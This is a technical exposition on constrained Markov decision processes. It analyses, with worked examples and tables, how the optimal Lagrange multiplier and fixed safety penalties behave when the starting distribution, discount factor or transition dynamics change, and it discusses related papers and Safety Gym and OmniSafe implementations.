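Suppose each episode lasts one step and begins in state A or state B. In both states the agent can take a safe action, with no reward and no cost, or a risky action with a cost of 1. The risky action earns a reward of 4 in A and 1 in B. The budget is 0.3.

If every episode begins in the same state, the agent takes the risk with probability 0.3, and λ* is 4 for A and 1 for B. If episodes can begin in either state, the agent uses the budget in A first, because each unit of cost yields four times as much reward there. When A has probability 0.1, taking every risk in A uses only 0.1 of the total budget of 0.3. The agent uses the remaining 0.2 in B, where one more unit of cost adds 1 unit of reward, so λ* = 1. When A has probability 0.5, the budget runs out before the agent can take every risk in A, so λ* = 4.

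A penalty of 2 makes the risky action worth 2 in A and −1 in B. The agent therefore always takes the risk in A and never in B, whatever the starting probabilities.

| Probability of A | λ* | Optimal policy | Best reward | Result of a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Risk always in A, with probability 2/9 in B | 0.6 | Cost 0.1, reward 0.4: overshoot by 0.2 |
| 0.3 | Anything from 1 to 4 | Risk always in A, never in B | 1.2 | Cost 0.3, reward 1.2: on budget and optimal |
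| 0.5 | 4 | Risk with probability 0.6 in A, never in B | 1.2 | Cost 0.5, reward 2: violation by 0.2 |

A penalty chosen when 30% of episodes began in A would keep the agent within budget. If that share rose to 50%, the agent would exceed the budget by two thirds under the same penalty, even with the same reward, cost and dynamics.

In this example λ* always equals one of the single-start multipliers, except at the kink, where it lies in the interval between them. With different actions, λ* can also be a single value strictly between them. This happens if two actions replace the risky action in A, one with reward 2 and cost 0.5 and the other with reward 3 and cost 1. If every episode begins in A, λ* is still 4, because the budget of 0.3 is too small for the agent to take even the lower-cost action every time. If half of all episodes begin in A, always taking the lower-cost action there uses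 0.25 of the 0.3 budget. The agent uses the remaining 0.05 by sometimes taking the higher-cost action instead, which earns 1 more reward for 0.5 more cost, so λ* = 2.

### Bounds on the new optimal value

Tercan and Ozay studied how much the optimal value can change when the starting distribution moves from μ₀, for which the designer has solved the CMDP, to some other μ₁. Their first bound uses the old dual solution. Since μ appears only in the dual's objective, the old values V and the old multiplier λ* remain feasible under μ₁ and give an upper bound:

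v₁(d) ≤ Σ_s μ₁(s) V(s) + λ*d,

where v₁(d) is the optimal value under μ₁. If V is the optimal value function of the penalised problem at λ*, the right-hand side is the new dual function at the old multiplier. The bound is then exact if and only if the old multiplier is still optimal.

The old policy can exceed the budget even when the bound predicts the new optimal value exactly. In the two-start example, suppose the designer solves the problem with A at probability 0.1. This gives λ* = 1, V(A) = 3 and V(B) = 0. If the probability of A rises to 0.2, the bound is 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 = 0.9, which equals the new optimal value. But the old policy takes the risk in B with probability 2/9, so its expected cost is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/9 ≈ 0.38, over the budget of 0.3. The new optimal policy lowers that probability to 1/8. If the probability of A rises to 0.5, the multiplier changes as well, and the bound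 of 1.8 is well above the true value of 1.2.

The second bound comes from perturbation analysis of linear programmes. It limits the combined change in the optimal occupancy measure x, the values V and the multiplier:

√(‖Δx‖² + ‖ΔV‖² + ‖Δλ*‖²) ≤ ‖R⁻¹‖ ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖.

The matrix R contains coefficients of the linear programme, arranged according to which state-action pairs and constraints are active. Tercan and Ozay adapt this inequality from earlier work on semidefinite programming and state it for changes of any size, but the two-start example contradicts it. R is the same for every probability of A between 0 and 0.3, so ‖R⁻¹‖ is fixed there, yet an arbitrarily small step across 0.3 makes λ* jump from 1 to 4. The inequality can therefore limit the change in λ* only while the active pairs stay the same. Their resulting upper bound on the optimal value still holds, because it is never tighter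 than the bound from the old dual solution.

Their third bound uses the fact that the optimal value is a concave function of μ. Let n be the number of states, m the largest probability in μ₁, v_u the optimal value under a uniform start and v_s the optimal value when every episode begins in s. One can write the uniform distribution as a weighted average of μ₁ and the single starts. By concavity, v_u is at least the same weighted average of their optimal values, which rearranges to

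v₁ ≤ m n v_u − Σ_s (m − μ₁(s)) v_s.

Concavity also gives a lower bound, v₁ ≥ Σ_s μ₁(s) v_s, because an agent with one budget pooled across starts can do at least as well as one that must meet the budget from each start separately. Both concavity bounds take a lot of computation because they require solving the CMDP from each starting state, and the upper bound also requires solving it for the uniform start. The other two methods need only the solution for μ₀.

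### Tests on random problems and a pendulum

To compare the upper bounds, Tercan and Ozay generated 100 random CMDPs, each with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. They solved each problem for a uniform start and then compared the bounds with the true optimal values at 150 other starting distributions. They grouped these distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of states.

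They ran the same comparison on a pendulum that an agent must hold upright by applying torque at its pivot. The pivot sits at the surface of a body of water, and buoyancy offsets half of gravity while the pendulum is submerged. One constraint limits the time under water, and the other limits energy use, which grows with the square of the torque. They divided angle and speed into 50 bins each and torque into seven levels, which gave a CMDP with 2,500 states and seven actions. They left out the concavity bound for the pendulum because it would have taken too long to compute.

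The table gives the median gap between each bound and the true value, as a percentage of the true value.

| Problem | Bound | Distance 0.25–0.5 | Distance 0.5–0.75 | Distance 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random CMDPs | Old dual solution | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.297 |
| Random CMDPs | Perturbation | 1.988 | 3.692 | 9.108 |
| Random CMDPs | Concavity | 9.006 | 18.703 | 61.241 |
| Water pendulum | Old dual solution | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
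| Water pendulum | Perturbation | 0.123 | 0.254 | 0.342 |

The old dual solution predicted the new value to within about 0.3% in the median case, even for the most distant starts. The old multipliers therefore nearly minimised the new dual functions. Using them as fixed penalties could still be a mistake, because the cost of the optimal policy for the penalised problem can jump at a penalty weight where the dual function barely changes.

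Tercan and Ozay also used the pendulum to test how policies perform when the starting distribution changes. They computed optimal policies for three distributions: one concentrated on upright starts, one concentrated on starts at the bottom, and a uniform one. They then drew 100 random starting distributions and counted how often each policy met both constraints and came within 0.01 of the best attainable reward. The policy for upright starts did both for 33% of the distributions, the policy for bottom starts for 1%, and the policy for uniform starts for 51%.

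The policy for upright starts violated the energy constraint under most other starting distributions. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little torque, so the policy could use a lot of torque in other states and still keep a low average as long as it rarely visited them. When episodes began in those states, the average rose above the limit. The other two policies met the constraints under a wider range of starts, but they sometimes used less torque than the limit allowed and lost a little reward.

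Solving the CMDP again for each of the 100 distributions to check the policies took about 16 minutes. Using the bound from the old dual solution instead of the true optimal value, the check took 0.03 seconds and gave pass rates of 26%, 1% and 51%. This faster check can reject a good policy but never accepts a bad one, because the bound is never below the optimal value and a fixed policy's cost can be computed exactly for any μ.

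Tercan and Ozay also took three starting distributions for which the policy for upright starts had failed the test, and looked for the greatest loss of reward over all mixtures of them. The old dual solution gave an upper bound of 0.29, and they found a loss of 0.24 by sampling. Checking only the three distributions would not have been enough, because the optimal value is concave in μ, so the loss can be larger at a mixture.

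### Solving again from a later state

If an agent reaches a new state partway through an episode and solves the CMDP again from there with the original budget, it can get a different multiplier and a different plan. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the original plan would still be optimal.

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, constructed an example in which the only optimal policy has this problem. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) reproduce it with numbers in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The agent maximises its long-run average reward per step and may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. From the starting state x, it enters chain 1 with probability 0.5 and stays there forever, earning no reward and spending 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it reaches state y, where it makes the only decision in the problem. Action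 a leads to chain 2, where it earns a reward of 10 per step. Action b leads to chain 3, where it earns 20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states.

If the agent starts at x, action b breaks the constraint, because the expected share of time in bad states would be 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 15%. The agent must therefore plan to take a. But if it solves the problem again at y with the original limit, b is acceptable and earns twice as much as a. The multiplier at y is then 0, because the limit no longer binds. The multiplier at x is at least 100, because a smaller penalty on time in bad states would leave b better than a.

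Chong and colleagues show that the multiplier from x remains valid at y if the agent adjusts the limit. Chain 1 has a 50% chance of using 20%, so the share z left for y must satisfy 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × z = 0.125, which gives z = 5%. Under this limit, a is again the right choice. They prove in general for long-run averages that, under their optimality conditions, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it can reach, with the same multiplier and a suitably changed constraint. The discounted case follows from dividing the budget as described above, with the later state in place of a starting state.

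This inconsistency appears when someone recomputes λ during the episode but keeps the original budget. Some methods avoid it by having the policy track its remaining budget. It also doesn't arise for an agent with a fixed penalty, because that agent's problem has no budget, so solving it again from y with the same λ gives the same answer.

Researchers disagree about whether the agent should accept the adjusted limit. Haviv regards the dependence on chain 1 as a defect of the constraint, since an agent at y will never enter that chain. He prefers sample-path constraints, which must hold with probability one rather than only on average. Chong and colleagues reply that his example would then have no feasible policy, because the agent enters chain 1 half the time and exceeds the limit there. They agree with Haviv that an average constraint can lead to strange policies. In one of their examples,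 a person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30% and has a small chance of winning a lottery. If that chance is below 1/11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because a win is too rare for its consequences to use up the 30% allowance. They recommend constraining only what the decision affects. In Haviv's example, this means limiting the time in bad states separately within chains 2 and 3, which makes b the right choice from both x and y.

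*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) also changes the constraint, by requiring that the agent's expected future cost from every state be no more than that of a given reference policy. One way to guarantee this is to allow an action only if its immediate cost, plus the reference policy's discounted expected cost from the next state, is no more than the reference policy's cost from the current state. The result is an ordinary decision process with fewer actions. It has a policy that is optimal from every starting state and needs no multiplier, but the restriction may exclude better policies that also satisfy the constraint.

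Separate limits can also reduce the agent's reward, because it can no longer offset a higher expected cost from one start with a lower one from another. In the two-start example with equal probabilities, an agent that had to keep its expected cost within 0.3 from each start would earn 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, compared with 1.2 under the pooled budget, but its policy would meet the budget under any starting distribution.

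### When the start does not matter

The starting distribution can be irrelevant when reward and cost are long-run averages per step. Any finite number of early steps has no effect on these averages, so the start matters only if it determines where the agent can end up.

Luo and Pappas (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*, analyse a problem of this kind, in which a scheduler works under a transmission limit much as in Sun and Pappas's sensor problem. If a policy eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting, its long-run averages are the same from every start. Luo and Pappas show that their system is communicating, meaning that the scheduler can get from any state to any other with positive probability. Their proof uses a scheduler that picks sources at random, ignoring the current state, and eventually visits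 every state. Because the system is communicating, the best penalised average for each λ is the same from every start, so the dual function and λ* are the same for every μ.

This argument fails in multichain problems, where a policy can lead to separate groups of states that the agent never leaves. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) notes that even the best average reward without a constraint may depend on the start in these problems. Haviv's example is multichain, and so are many safety problems. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) considers an agent that must reach a target while avoiding an unsafe set with a required probability. Every policy in that setting is multichain, because an episode can end in either the target or the unsafe set, which are separate. The paper handles Haviv's counterexample by treating the problem as a zero-sum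 game and computing the Lagrangian by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state.

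## How the multiplier depends on the discount factor

The discount factor γ affects λ* by setting the relative weight of rewards and costs that arrive at different times, and by determining how much cost per step a given total budget allows. The two-state example shows only the effect of timing, because its budget is zero. The menu of rest, walk and run shows only the effect on the budget, because each option's reward and cost arrive together.

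### Rewards and costs that arrive at different times

In the two-state example, an agent that moves right earns 1 immediately and 1 at every later step, a total of 1/(1 − γ). The move costs 1, but each later step in the right state takes 1 off the total cost. The net cost of moving is therefore

1 − γ/(1 − γ) = (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ).

Staying left forever earns nothing and costs nothing. Waiting a step before moving multiplies both the reward and the net cost by γ, so their ratio is the same whenever the agent moves. While the constraint binds, the multiplier is this ratio:

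λ* = 1/(1 − 2γ).

The constraint binds if an agent that always moves right would exceed the budget. If that agent starts on the left with probability β, its cost is [β(1 − 2γ) − (1 − β)]/(1 − γ), which is positive exactly when β(1 − γ) > 1/2. For β = 0.75, this means γ < 1/3.

| γ | λ* | Best probability of staying left at each step | Best reward | Result of a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
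| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.5 | Cost −0.25, reward 0.25: overshoot |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 1/2 | 0.83 | Cost −0.31, reward 0.31: overshoot |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2/9 | 1.25 | Cost 0.07, reward 1.43: violation |
| 1/3 | Anything from 0 to 3 | 0 | 1.5 | Cost 0, reward 1.5: on budget and optimal |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | Cost −0.17, reward 1.67: under budget at no loss |

As γ approaches 1/3 from below, λ* rises towards 3. Above 1/3 it is 0, because the later savings offset the cost of the move and the constraint no longer binds. Even when λ* is large, the constraint may reduce the agent's reward only slightly. At γ = 0.3, ignoring the constraint would put the agent only 0.07 over budget and increase its reward by only 0.18.

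The starting probability β does not appear in the formula for λ*, but it determines the discount factor at which the formula stops applying. λ* rises to β/(1 − β) at γ = 1 − 1/(2β), then drops to zero. If the agent starts on the left 90% of the time, λ* reaches 9 before it drops.

Raising γ can also lower the multiplier. Suppose an agent can choose once, at the start of an episode, to earn a reward of 10 after m steps at a cost of 1 after n steps, and the budget allows this only some of the time. Then λ* = 10γ^(m−n). If the reward comes five steps after the cost, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises λ* from 5.9 to 9.5. If the cost comes five steps after the reward, the same change lowers λ* from 16.9 to 10.5.

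In larger problems λ* can rise and fall several times, but only finitely often. Carmon and Shwartz (2008) show in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* that the discounted value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor, each of degree at most the number of states. The pair of deterministic policies that determines λ* can change only at values of γ that satisfy some equation between such ratios. Each such equation either holds for every γ or has finitely many solutions. As γ goes from 0 to 1, λ* therefore follows a finite number of formulas like 1/(1 − 2γ), possibly with jumps between them.

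Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid-world task in which agents earned rewards for creating patterns of living cells but usually destroyed them by accident some steps later. Because of this delay, the experimenters kept γ at 0.97. A larger γ would have given creation and destruction equal weight, leaving the agents no reason to create anything. In a navigation task without such rewards, the experimenters varied both γ and the penalty on side effects, and the overall score depended only weakly on γ and much more on the penalty. The tasks had no cost budget, so the results do not measure λ*, but they suggest that the importance of γ varies a great deal from task to task.

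### A fixed total budget over a longer horizon

An agent that incurs the same cost c at every step has a discounted total cost of c/(1 − γ), so a total budget of d allows a cost of d(1 − γ) per step. If d is positive and fixed, raising γ tightens the constraint.

Suppose that at every step the agent chooses from the options in the budget section: rest (reward 0, cost 0), walk (reward 4, cost 1) or run (reward 6, cost 3). Its choice doesn't affect later steps. As before, λ* is 4 for a per-step budget below 1, and 1 for a per-step budget between 1 and 3. A total budget of 2 gives the following results.

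| γ | Budget per step | λ* | Best total reward | Result of a penalty of 2 (always walk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1 | 5.75 | Cost 1.25, reward 5: overshoot by 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Anything from 1 to 4 | 8 | Cost 2, reward 8: on budget and optimal |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 8 | Cost 10, reward 40: violation by 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 4 | 8 | Cost 100, reward 400: violation by 98 |

The penalised agent walks at every γ, because none of its actions has delayed consequences. Changing γ only changes how much cost per step the budget allows. Above γ = 0.5, the best total reward stays at 8, because the agent gets at most 4 units of reward per unit of cost and the budget allows 2 units of cost however long the horizon is. The multiplier also stops rising, while the crude Slater bound continues to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

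A designer can remove this effect by multiplying J_r, J_c and d by 1 − γ and holding the scaled budget (1 − γ)d fixed when γ changes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* scales its thresholds this way in the linear programme. The scaling does not change λ* at any single γ, but fixing the scaled budget instead of d changes how λ* varies with γ. With a scaled budget of 2, the menu has λ* = 1 at every γ. In the two-state example the budget is zero with or without scaling, so λ* still rises as 1/(1 − 2γ). Even with normalisation, a penalty chosen for one discount factor may therefore be wrong for another when costs and rewards arrive at different times.

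Whether to hold d or (1 − γ)d fixed depends on what the budget represents. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, mention that discounting can model a system with a geometric lifetime, one that survives each step with probability γ. Its expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the discounted total is the expected total over that lifetime. If a machine has to last on one tank of fuel, it is natural to fix the total d, and a longer-lived machine then has less fuel per step. If a regulation limits emissions per day, it is natural to fix the per-step budget (1 − γ)d.

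### Different discount factors for reward and cost

Reward and cost may also call for different discount factors. Feinberg and Shwartz give the example of computer components, whose prices fall at an exponential rate that has nothing to do with the interest rate. Let γ_r be the discount factor for reward and γ_c the one for cost. Without the constant λd, the Lagrangian is

E[Σ_t γ_r^t r(s_t,a_t) − λ Σ_t γ_c^t c(s_t,a_t)] = E[Σ_t γ_r^t (r(s_t,a_t) − λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t c(s_t,a_t))].

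The effective penalty at time t is λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t. If γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.95, the penalty falls to 1.6% of its initial value after 100 steps. If γ_c is larger than γ_r, it grows without limit. The constrained problem still has an optimal multiplier, but that multiplier equals the effective penalty only at t = 0.

In the repeated menu, let γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, so that the effective penalty is 0.5 × 1.1^t. The agent runs for the first 8 steps, while the penalty is below 1, walks for the next 14, while it is between 1 and 4, and then rests forever. This plan has a discounted cost of 35.3 and a discounted reward of 47.5, which is optimal for a budget of 35.3. The best stationary policy with the same budget walks 35% of the time and has a discounted reward of 14.1. No fixed penalty w can produce the optimal plan. The ranking of the three options by r − wc is the same at every step,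 so a plan that uses all three could be optimal only if they tied, and no value of w makes all three tie.

In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), Feinberg and Shwartz proved that this failure of stationary policies can occur even in finite models. For a sum of rewards with different discount factors, there may be some ε > 0 such that every stationary policy, randomised or not, falls more than ε short of the optimum from some starting state. They also proved that a finite model always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the time, and after finitely many steps only on the current state.

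*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) reviews the argument. Adding the time to the state turns the problem into an ordinary decision process with a single discount factor, the largest of the originals. Rewards with smaller discount factors then carry weights that shrink over time. Eventually, the most these rewards could add together is less than the loss from the smallest mistake on the reward with the largest discount factor, so from then on the agent takes only actions that are optimal for that reward.

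In the menu example, cost fades more slowly than reward. The smallest cost mistake is to walk instead of resting, which loses λ × 1 = 0.5. The total reward can vary by at most 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. The agent must therefore rest once 60 × (0.9/0.99)^t is below 0.5, which happens at t = 51. It actually begins resting at t = 22, so the bound is loose. In general, if γ_c > γ_r and λ is positive, the agent eventually minimises cost, and reward only breaks ties. If γ_c < γ_r, it eventually maximises reward, and cost only breaks ties. Changing λ shifts when the agent switches but not its final behaviour, apart from ties.

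Feinberg and Shwartz extended the theory to constraints in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995). If any policy satisfies the constraints, then some optimal policy randomises only before a certain step and is stationary and deterministic afterwards. In total, randomisation adds no more actions than there are constraints. This bound was new even for a single discount factor, where a stationary policy may have to randomise repeatedly. In the two-state example with γ = 0.2, an agent following the optimal stationary policy tosses a fair coin at every step it spends on the left. The agent could instead randomise once, moving right at the first step with probability 5/9 and otherwise staying left forever. Both policies have the same cost and reward.

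Unequal discount factors also make the problem harder to solve. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for minimising one discounted cost subject to a limit on another with a different discount factor. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 result by Feinberg that even checking whether a stationary policy can meet all the limits is NP-hard for m states and 2m − 1 constraints with distinct discount factors. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist.

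Feinberg and Shwartz point out that a discounted reward with a penalty on long-run average cost may have no optimal policy. On the repeated menu, an agent could run for a long time and then rest forever. Its average cost would be zero however long it ran first, so it could always gain a little more reward by starting to rest one step later. But if it never rested, its average cost would be 3.

### Discounted training with an undiscounted limit

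Software for constrained reinforcement learning often applies the cost limit to the undiscounted total over an episode, while the learning algorithm discounts future costs. The multiplier then responds to the undiscounted total, but the policy is trained on discounted costs.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost functions. Its formal problem uses undiscounted sums for both reward and cost. By default, the cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so an agent may average up to 25 unsafe steps per episode, a rate of 0.025 per step. The paper's list of hyperparameters does not include a discount factor, so we can't tell from it whether the policy updates used discounted costs.

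The code of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, is more explicit. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the update as

λ ← max(λ + η(J_c − d), 0),

where η is a step size. The formula does not specify whether J_c is discounted. In the code, OmniSafe adds up the original cost of each step without a discount factor, and its PPO-Lagrangian implementation passes the average of these episode totals to the multiplier update. PPO is a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. For the policy update, the code uses advantages, which estimate how much an action changes future reward or cost compared with the policy's usual behaviour. The documentation lists separate discount factors for reward and cost. Unless the user sets the cost discount factor to 1, λ therefore responds to undiscounted cost while the policy responds to discounted cost.

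Discounted and undiscounted costs can differ greatly. At γ = 0.99, an agent with an unsafe rate of 0.025 throughout a 1,000-step episode has an undiscounted cost of 25 but a discounted cost of 2.5. If a designer applied the limit of 25 to the discounted cost, the agent could be unsafe on a quarter of its steps. No single conversion factor works for all policies, because the discounted cost depends on when the unsafe steps occur. Twenty-five unsafe steps have a discounted cost of 22.2 at the start of an episode and about 0.001 at the end.

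If λ settles at a positive value, the average undiscounted cost equals the limit, so the agent satisfies the constraint, but it may do so with the wrong behaviour. Suppose a robot makes two separate decisions at the start of an episode. It can take a shortcut, which earns 2 and costs 1 immediately, and it can skip maintenance, which earns 1 immediately and costs 1 about 230 steps later. The undiscounted limit is 1, so the best plan is to take the shortcut and do the maintenance, for a reward of 2. At γ = 0.99, the delayed cost has only a tenth of its full weight in training, so the shortcut is worth 2 − λ and skipping maintenance is worth 1 − 0.1λ.

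| Weight λ in training | What the robot does | Undiscounted cost (limit 1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Takes the shortcut and skips maintenance | 2 | 3 |
| Between 2 and 10 | Only skips maintenance | 1 | 1 |
| Above 10 | Neither | 0 | 0 |

Starting from a low value, the update raises the weight λ until it passes 2, then stops because the cost equals the limit. The robot earns half of what it could, and no other weight would produce the best plan under discounted training. In the fully undiscounted problem, any weight between 1 and 2 would produce that plan, but under discounted training those weights lead to a cost of 2, twice the limit.

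Any fixed weight is an optimal multiplier for some discounted budget. For the weight of just over 2, that budget is 0.1, the discounted cost of skipping maintenance. Updating λ on undiscounted cost therefore results in a discounted budget that nobody chose and that depends on γ. The weight from such a training run may not be λ* for the stated limit, whether the limit applies to discounted or undiscounted cost.

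The simplest remedy is to measure cost the same way in training and in the limit. Setting the limit on discounted cost does this, but it changes the requirement. Moving γ closer to 1 for both reward and cost reduces the discrepancy, but the agent must then learn from more distant consequences.

Setting only the cost discount factor to 1 gives delayed costs their full weight, but at γ_r = 0.99 it also makes the effective penalty in the Lagrangian grow about 23,000-fold over a 1,000-step episode. OmniSafe's code combines the two advantages as (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage)/(1 + λ), with the same λ at every step. Its policy update therefore does not follow the gradient of that Lagrangian, which would require the weight on the cost advantage to change with time.

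## How the multiplier depends on the transition dynamics

Like the discount factor, the transition probabilities P can change λ* even while the same state-action pairs stay active. A change in P can alter both the reward gained per unit of cost and how often the policy can take costly actions within the budget. These two effects can move λ* in opposite directions.

### A move that sometimes fails

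In the two-state example, suppose that an attempt to move right succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent on the left. Each attempt has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, whether or not it succeeds. Once the agent is on the right, every step has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, as before.

While the constraint binds, the agent at weight λ* is indifferent between staying left, which is worth 0, and trying to move. A failed attempt puts it back in a state worth 0, so only the attempt itself and the chance of success count. One attempt adds 1 + γq/(1 − γ) to reward and 1 − γq/(1 − γ) to cost. Dividing one by the other gives

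λ* = (1 − γ + γq)/(1 − γ − γq).

At q = 1, this expression reduces to 1/(1 − 2γ), the formula from the previous section. At q = 0, it equals 1 for every γ, because the agent never reaches the right and each attempt's reward and cost arrive together.

The agent tries at every step if the penalty is below λ* and never tries if it is above λ*. The table gives the results for γ = 0.3, a budget of 0, and a probability β = 0.75 of starting on the left.

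| q | λ* | Best reward within budget | Penalty below λ* (always tries) | Penalty above λ* (never tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | Cost 0.71, reward 1.43 | Cost −0.36, reward 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.91 | Cost 0.34, reward 1.43 | Cost −0.36, reward 0.36 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | Cost 0.07, reward 1.43 | Cost −0.36, reward 0.36 |

A penalty of 1.55, correct at q = 0.5, is too low at q = 1, where the agent always moves and exceeds the budget by about 0.07. A penalty of 2.5, correct at q = 1, is too high at q = 0.5, where the agent never tries to move and earns 0.36 when it could earn 0.91.

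As in the previous section, the formula stops applying once its value reaches β/(1 − β), which is 3 here. That never happens at γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.4, λ* rises from 1 at q = 0 to 3 at q = 0.75, then drops to 0.

When q changes, retraining with the old penalty and reusing the old policy can lead to opposite errors. At q = 0.5, the best stationary policy tries to move with probability 7/15 at each step on the left. If q falls to 0, that policy exceeds the budget by 0.14, because the agent keeps using budget on attempts that never succeed. An agent retrained at q = 0 with the old penalty of 1.55 would never try, and would be 0.36 under budget. If q rises to 1, the old policy is 0.12 under budget, while the retrained agent exceeds the budget.

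### More accidents can call for a smaller penalty

A less reliable move raises the net cost of each attempt but lowers λ*, because each attempt also yields less reward. λ* can also fall when the dynamics become more dangerous.

Suppose that all costs in the menu of rest, walk and run, with rewards of 0, 4 and 6, come from accidents. Walking leads to an accident with probability 0.1k and running with probability 0.3k, where k is the hazard level. An accident takes the agent to a state where it incurs a discounted cost of 10. Only the transition probabilities depend on k, and the cost function is fixed. The expected cost is k for walking and 3k for running, so k = 1 gives the original menu. The budget is 2.

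Below k = 2/3, the agent can always run without exceeding the budget, so λ* = 0. Between 2/3 and 2, it mixes walking and running. Running instead of walking earns 2 more and uses 2k more of the budget, so λ* = 1/k. Above k = 2, always walking would exceed the budget, so the agent mixes walking with resting and λ* = 4/k.

| Hazard k | λ* | Best reward | Result of a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
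| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | Runs: cost 1.5, reward 6, under budget at no loss |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 5.5 | Runs: cost 2.4, reward 6, violation by 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | Walking and running tie: cost anywhere from 1 to 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 4.33 | Walks: cost 1.5, reward 4, overshoot by 0.5 |
| 2 | Anything from 0.5 to 2 | 4 | Walks: cost 2, reward 4, on budget and optimal |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.67 | Walks: cost 3, reward 4, violation by 1 |

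As the hazard rises from 0.8 to 1.5, the correct penalty falls by almost half. A penalty of 1 is too low to satisfy the constraint when the hazard is 0.8 and higher than necessary when it is 1.5. At k = 3, a penalty of 1 is again too low.

As with the doubled costs in the section on the budget, multiplying every expected cost by k amounts to dividing the budget by k. If v and λ₁* are the optimal value and multiplier at k = 1, the best reward at hazard k is v(d/k), and its slope with respect to d is

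λ*(k) = λ₁*(d/k)/k.

The division by k outside the bracket lowers λ*, because each unit of cost yields less reward. The division inside the bracket raises λ* or leaves it unchanged, because a smaller effective budget makes the agent give up more valuable uses of cost. On a straight segment of v, only the outer division has any effect, so λ* falls. At a kink, the inner division takes effect abruptly and λ* jumps up.

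In a large problem where v looks smooth, the effect of k on λ* depends on how quickly the slope of v changes. λ* rises with k if cutting the budget by 1% steepens v by more than 1%, and falls if it steepens v by less. For example, λ* falls as 1/√k if v(d) is proportional to √d, and rises in proportion to k if v(d) is a constant minus 1/d. If v is logarithmic, a 1% cut steepens v by about 1%, so λ* is the same at every hazard level.

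Accidents may also reduce reward, for example by ending the episode early. If the agent loses ℓ units of reward for each unit of cost, its reward already contains a penalty of ℓ, so λ* falls by ℓ, or to zero if ℓ exceeds the original multiplier. With ℓ = 0.5 and k = 1, the menu needs an explicit penalty of only 0.5.

### The derivative of the multiplier

For a general CMDP, the effect of a small change ΔP follows from the active equations, which determine λ* and the values V(s) of the penalised problem. Differentiating them gives, for every active pair (s,a),

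ΔV(s) + c(s,a) Δλ* − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) ΔV(s′) = γ Σ_{s′} ΔP(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The right-hand side is the discounted change in the value of the next state, at the old values V. To isolate Δλ*, multiply each equation by ∂x(s,a)/∂d, the rate at which the optimal occupancy measure changes with the budget, and add them up. A change in the budget adds no new starts, so these rates satisfy the flow equations with zero on the right-hand side, and all the ΔV terms cancel. The rates multiplied by the costs add up to 1, because one more unit of budget means one more unit of cost. What remains is

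Δλ* = γ Σ_{s,a} (∂x(s,a)/∂d) Σ_{s′} ΔP(s′|s,a) V(s′).

As the budget d grows, the agent shifts between two deterministic policies π_a and π_b that differ in one state. The rate ∂x/∂d at which the occupancy measure x changes is therefore the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures divided by the difference between their costs.

λ* therefore rises if the new dynamics lead to better next states after actions that the agent takes more often when it has more budget. It falls if they do so after actions that the agent gives up as the budget grows. The optimal value responds differently. Its change is

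Δv = γ Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) Σ_{s′} ΔP(s′|s,a) V(s′),

which depends on how often the agent uses each pair. A change in the dynamics can therefore alter the reward a great deal and leave λ* alone. This happens, for instance, if the change affects only states that the agent passes through before it reaches the state where it randomises, and to which it never returns. Such a change has the same effect as a new starting distribution.

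In the two-state example, a higher q moves probability from the left state, worth 0, to the right state, worth (1 + λ*)/(1 − γ). One more unit of budget allows (1 − γ)/(1 − γ − γq) more discounted attempts. The formula gives

dλ*/dq = γ(1 + λ*)/(1 − γ − γq) = 2γ(1 − γ)/(1 − γ − γq)²,

which agrees with direct differentiation. At γ = 0.3 and q = 0.5 the derivative is 1.39. It predicts a multiplier of 1.68 at q = 0.6, where the exact value is 1.69.

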